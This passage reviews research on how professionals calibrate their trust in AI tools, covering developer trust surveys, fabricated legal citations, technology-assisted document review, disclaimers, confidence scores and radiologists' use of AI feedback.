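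Trust among users in 2025 was therefore between 36% and 42%, with the higher figure correct if no non-users trusted AI. It had fallen by between one and seven points since 2024, not ten. These estimates assume that a similar mix of people answered each question. New users could explain even a seven-point fall. With existing users' views unchanged, trust would still have dropped from 43% to 36% if only one in ten new users trusted AI.

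The pool of survey respondents may have changed in other ways. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), trust ranged from 56% in India to 22% in Germany, so a different mix of countries would change the average. The number of respondents also fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents volunteer and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who now get their answers from a chatbot visit the site less, so the survey may increasingly miss the people who trust AI most.

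Developers may also have met more errors because they gave AI harder work. Suppose a tool succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and nine in ten of the tasks a developer gives it are easy. She sees it succeed 85% of the time. A year later, it succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 55% of hard ones, but half of her tasks are now hard, so she sees it succeed only 75% of the time. She might conclude that the tool had got worse, even though it had improved on both kinds of task.

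There is some evidence that people are giving AI harder tasks. Among people learning to code, the share who said AI handles complex tasks well fell from 41.5% in 2024 to 33.7% in 2025. The tools probably weren't getting worse at complex tasks, so the learners may have been trying harder ones or expecting more. In 2024, 4.5% of AI users used it to deploy and monitor software. In 2026, 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The two questions were worded differently, and neither survey measured how hard the tasks were.

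Stack Overflow attributes the fall in trust to frustration with AI's mistakes. In 2025, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI code takes more time. Developers could have these complaints even if the tools had improved, because nearly correct code takes longer to diagnose than code that obviously fails. Lower trust could also have been more accurate, because the survey ran in May and June 2025, when METR's first group of developers were overestimating how much AI helped them. But the developers surveyed didn't estimate how often AI is right, so nobody can tell whether trust was better calibrated in 2024 or 2025.

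Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed the answer options for its question about trust in AI, which makes its comparison with 2025 misleading. It reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, up from 31%, and presents this as a recovery. (Stack Overflow has also published 33% and 29% for 2025. The 29% appears to leave out the few who trusted AI "highly".) The 87% includes 48% who trust output when they can easily verify it and 16% who trust AI for low-risk tasks only. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose either answer in 2026 without changing her mind.

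The new question is still more informative than the old one because its answers distinguish between situations. Only 7% trust AI for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12% don't trust it for most tasks. The answers fit how developers use AI. Most (67%) use it to write code in areas they know, where they can judge the result, and far fewer use it on live systems.

Daily users trust AI more than weekly users. Experience might raise trust, but people who trust a tool are also likely to use it more often. Stack Overflow finds the most distrust among developers with long professional experience, who may notice more faults in the code or work on harder problems.

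### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people judge an AI system separately on each task it performs. Their 240 participants checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with help from what appeared to be one AI system. The researchers had scripted its answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants repeatedly estimated its accuracy and chose whether to accept its output or act on their own.

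A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. For example, if the evidence justified raising an estimate from 50% to 70%, a participant would typically raise it only to 60%.

If one lawyer thinks a chatbot gets 95% of her emails right and a colleague thinks it gets 65% right, the same rate of carry-over would make the first lawyer's initial estimate of its citation accuracy 9 to 12 percentage points higher. She notices most mistakes in an email immediately, but she may never find out that the chatbot missed a precedent. Her opinion of its legal research could therefore depend largely on how well it writes emails.

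Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would reset her beliefs for each new task. That seems too strict, because a model that does well on one task is often good at others. Success on one task is therefore some evidence about the next, though not very reliable evidence. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is strong overall but did badly in Harvey's drafting benchmark. Optimism about AI in general may also explain some of the link between people's estimates for different tasks. The slow updating is harder to justify, though how much a rational person should update depends on how sure she was at first.

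### Do people check more after meeting fabricated citations?

An obvious error might teach people faster than a series of small ones. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India about fabricated citations and how often they check what AI gives them. Students who had come across several fabricated citations averaged 4.2 out of 5 for checking, while those who had come across none averaged 2.8.

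The same study shows why students who don't check may miss errors. The researchers gave three AI systems 60 contract-law problems and asked each to rate its confidence in its verdict from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The instructions to act as a senior judge and reach a definite conclusion may have raised the systems' stated confidence, but a student who relied on a confident tone would still have accepted wrong verdicts.

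John and colleagues write that students often check citations because they have encountered fabricated ones before. But they call their evidence preliminary, and a survey that questions each student once can't show which came first. Students who check more will also find more fabrications. Suppose 5 in every 100 citations are fabricated. A student who looks up 80 will find about four, while one who looks up ten will more often than not find none. The survey would therefore link checking to encountering fabrications even if no student had ever changed her habits.

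Something else could also cause both. Final-year students may have used AI for more research and also learned to check citations in class. Students with a strict teacher may check more and hear more about fabrications. The scores also come from the students' own reports, and someone who remembers being fooled may be more inclined to say that she checks. The researchers recruited a convenience sample through law schools, so the averages may not hold for Indian law students in general.

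Questioning the same people repeatedly would at least establish the order of events. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) used this design, with the same questions about the coding tool GitHub Copilot before a lecture, after it and after a project. An experiment could test whether encountering an error changes how people check AI output. Researchers could give every student an AI-written memo, plant a fabricated citation in a random half of the memos, and reveal it to the students who received it. A month later, they could count how many citations each student looks up in a new memo. If the students who had seen the fabrication looked up more, the encounter would be the likely cause. To learn whether their trust was also better calibrated, the researchers would have to ask how many citations in 100 the students expect to be false.

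## What helps professionals rely on AI only when it is right?

Professionals rarely learn from daily use how often a tool is wrong, so researchers have tried other ways to inform them. Most of the methods they have tested raise or lower people's trust in everything a tool produces, without helping them spot its errors. The more promising ones tell people something about the particular answer. However, lawyers have had good evidence of the reliability of one kind of legal software for over a decade.

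### Document review in litigation

In a US lawsuit, each side usually has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching hundreds of thousands of emails. In technology-assisted review, software sorts the documents into relevant and irrelevant, and lawyers check samples of the result. They calculate two rates:

recall = relevant documents selected ÷ all relevant documents

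precision = relevant documents selected ÷ all documents selected

Suppose a company has 100,000 emails and the software selects 10,000. Lawyers read a random 500 of these and find that 400 are relevant, so precision is about 80% and the selection contains about 8,000 relevant emails. They then read a random 1,000 of the 90,000 rejected emails and find 20 relevant, or 2%, which suggests the software missed about 1,800. Recall is therefore about 8,000 ÷ 9,800 = 82%. Because of chance in the second sample alone, true recall could be anywhere from about 74% to 88%, but the lawyers can narrow that range by reading more rejected emails.

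Courts have accepted such software based on measurements like these. According to Williams, this is because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate.

An error rate for AI-generated memos takes more work to estimate than one for email sorting, and it goes out of date sooner. A lawyer may need a minute to label an email, but far longer to check a memo for missing precedents. The emails she samples come from the same 100,000 she is sorting, whereas an error rate from last month's memos applies to next month's only if the questions are similar and the vendor hasn't changed the model. Courts also tolerate fewer errors in generated text. A court may accept a search that finds 82% of the relevant emails, but not a brief in which 18% of the cited cases don't exist.

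### Process in place of evidence

Williams, who works for New York's courts, argues that the state's legal institutions have used procedures in place of missing evidence. Williams examined court rules, ethics opinions, bar association reports and training materials, and found repeated requests for error rates, independent tests and lists of tasks unsuitable for AI. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate". A state bar committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were unavailable. It doubted that lawyers can supervise tools they don't understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability.

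Instead of error rates, lawyers get written policies, training courses, checklists and instructions to review everything. Firms that try a tool on a few documents seldom share the results, and specialists can't supply figures that nobody has collected. Bar officials advise legal aid organisations to measure their own error rates, but these organisations have little money or technical expertise. At least one New York judge has improvised tests of an AI tool while deciding a case.

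Williams's argument is persuasive for checks that take a lot of work. A firm can't sensibly decide whether to redo the research behind every memo without some idea of how often the memos omit something. The argument is weaker for invented cases, because lawyers can meet their duty to verify citations by looking up every one, whatever the error rate. Williams also somewhat overstates the lack of evidence. The four studies of legal AI that Williams reviews don't include Vals AI's benchmarks, which score recent models on several legal tasks. But those benchmarks don't measure how often lawyers would catch the errors, which Williams rightly considers just as important.

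There is little evidence that training helps professionals rely on AI only when it is right. NEJM Clinician notes that the physicians who did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors had all completed a course on AI. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### What better evidence would cost

Williams proposes that computer scientists and lawyers build a shared system for testing legal AI. It would report error rates separately for each task and type of error. Users would set their own limits on errors, so a lawyer could accept more invented citations in exploratory notes than in a brief. Researchers would maintain public benchmarks and rerun them when the tools or the law changed. Firms could also run the tests on their own files without exposing clients' data.

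Tests on a firm's own files are valuable because public questions may not resemble its work, but a small firm can't learn much from such tests. Suppose it grades 50 memos and finds five unacceptable. The estimated error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 22%. If an expert needs two hours to grade each memo, the test takes 100 hours, and a new model may make it obsolete within months. Firms could pool their results, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an acceptable memo. The effort seems justified for tasks that thousands of lawyers share, and much less so for unusual ones.

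A lawyer who knows a tool's exact error rate knows how carefully to check its work, but still doesn't know which memo to reject. Separate rates for each task and type of error help more because they show her where to look, as in the 50-state surveys. These figures help only if people use them. About a third of the Danish physicians barely changed their estimates after seeing an AI result whose accuracy they knew.

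### Warnings and disclosures

A general warning can reduce overreliance without helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a tool produces 90 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, and a reviewer accepts 80 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. After a warning, she rejects a fifth of the outputs she would have accepted, right and wrong alike. She now catches 6 wrong outputs instead of 5, but rejects 16 more right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does more than 16 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

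*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three changes to AI advice and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally reduced reliance on right advice too. Its 400 online participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. The disclaimer helped people rely on the advice more appropriately in the logic questions, but not in the estimates. Implied answers helped people keep their own good answers, but took significantly longer to process.

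Telling people about a tool's specific weaknesses has not worked much better. In the UK study of skin-lesion assessments, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, researchers showed some participants that rotating or blurring a picture could change the program's prediction. This had a small and inconsistent effect, and showing examples of confident or unconfident predictions had no detectable effect. What participants learned beforehand explained only about 3% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the program's performance. That match didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never found out which predictions were right.

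*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence. Its evidence is weak because the 52 respondents only rated their own trust, and the researchers didn't measure whether respondents had read the disclaimer.

### Showing radiologists their own results

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues gave eight radiologists personal feedback. For each of 75 patients, the radiologists first looked for prostate cancer in an MRI scan, then saw an AI program's prediction and could change their diagnosis. At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw her accuracy with and without the program, and the program's accuracy alone. The radiologists then read 100 cases, 50 of them from the first round, with the program's prediction visible from the start.

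| | Accuracy on the 50 shared cases |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% |
| Radiologists with AI, before feedback | 65.7% |
| Radiologists with AI, after feedback | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The feedback brought no detectable improvement, and the radiologists' average rating of their trust in the program fell from 3 to 2.5 out of 5.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the radiologists relied on the program too little, and their first-round counts support this. The radiologists and the program initially disagreed on 181 of 600 readings. The radiologists switched to the program's answer in 29 of the 109 readings where it was right (27%) and in 8 of the 72 where it was wrong (11%). They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they would have got 16 more of the 181 readings right by always following the program.

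Their low trust is still understandable. The program was right in 69.3% of first-round cases, but only 23 of the 75 patients had significant cancer, so a program that always answered "no cancer" would have been right just as often. The real program was far more useful because it found 83% of the cancers. The feedback included that figure, but the radiologists may have paid more attention to the unimpressive overall accuracy.

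The study had only eight participants, all of whom received feedback, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also changed when the prediction appeared, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

A majority vote of the eight AI-assisted radiologists was right in 73.3% of first-round cases, four points better than the program. In the second round, the vote was right in 75% of cases and the program in 76%. Even if voting did help, few hospitals could pay for eight readings of each scan.

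### Confidence scores

Professionals often ask for tools that show confidence levels. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand and 10 AI experts. One radiologist said she trusts the software more "when it shows confidence levels". Her greater trust is an improvement only if those levels are accurate and she can use them to decide which results to doubt.

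Accurate confidence scores don't guarantee that people will use them well. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 online workers a program's rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Adjusting the program reduced the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequency of rain from about nine points to less than one, but the workers did not report trusting it more. Their decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely only when the researchers also exaggerated the probabilities, because people tend to treat a high probability as lower than it is.

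Exaggeration is a poor remedy for professionals, because a doctor who takes an inflated figure at face value will be misled, and following a program more closely helps only when the program is right. Nizri and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve their decisions.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging result. In this trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than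 the other group, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

The general accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it couldn't show physicians which advice to reject. The case ratings could do this and probably explain most of the benefit, but the trial tested the ratings and the general figure together. A higher total score doesn't prove that physicians got better at telling good advice from bad, because half the advice was wrong and general caution might also have raised scores. Language models may also spot planted errors more easily than the errors ChatGPT makes itself, because different models can have the same weaknesses.

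### Explanations and sources

Explanations often make a tool more persuasive whether or not it is right. In an experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a language model's explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The highlighting in the hotel-review experiment was a partial exception because it slightly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

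In the language-model experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Yet physicians in another study gave up about two thirds of their right answers when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. Both results make sense if a source helps mainly when readers open it and notice that it doesn't support the answer. A citation they only glance at may make the answer seem more credible.

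The medical review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Tools that make checking easier may therefore help more than tools that give long explanations. A legal research tool could show the passage of a judgment that supposedly supports each sentence of its answer, although this wouldn't reveal whether the tool had left out a relevant case.

### Knowing one's own ability

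Whether to follow a tool depends on the user's accuracy as well as the tool's. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. Their participants were 732 US adults from the crowdwork site Prolific, who were not recruited for professional expertise. For each of 160 photographs, participants estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI prediction for half the photographs and knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

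The AI's help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Caplin and colleagues also compared participants' confidence with their accuracy when working alone. About 80% were overconfident. Among people of equal ability, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained an extra 1.4 points from the AI. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly ten points. Overconfidence did more harm when the AI was right, and underconfidence did more when it was wrong.

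Even so, 68% of the people who had the AI's help would have done better by copying its answers. Without AI, a participant at the 75th percentile was 5.8 points more accurate than one at the 25th. With AI, the gap was 3.9 points, and Caplin and colleagues calculate that it would shrink to 2.3 if everyone judged their own accuracy correctly.

The researchers randomly assigned the AI's help but not self-knowledge, so people who judged themselves well may have differed in other ways that made them better at using advice. The measure also compares average confidence with average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a person who knows she is right 65% of the time also knows which answers are wrong. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve self-assessment, sometimes in under an hour, but they didn't test whether trained people use AI better. Training for lawyers or doctors would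 probably have to be specific to the task, since they may judge themselves well in their own specialty and badly outside it.
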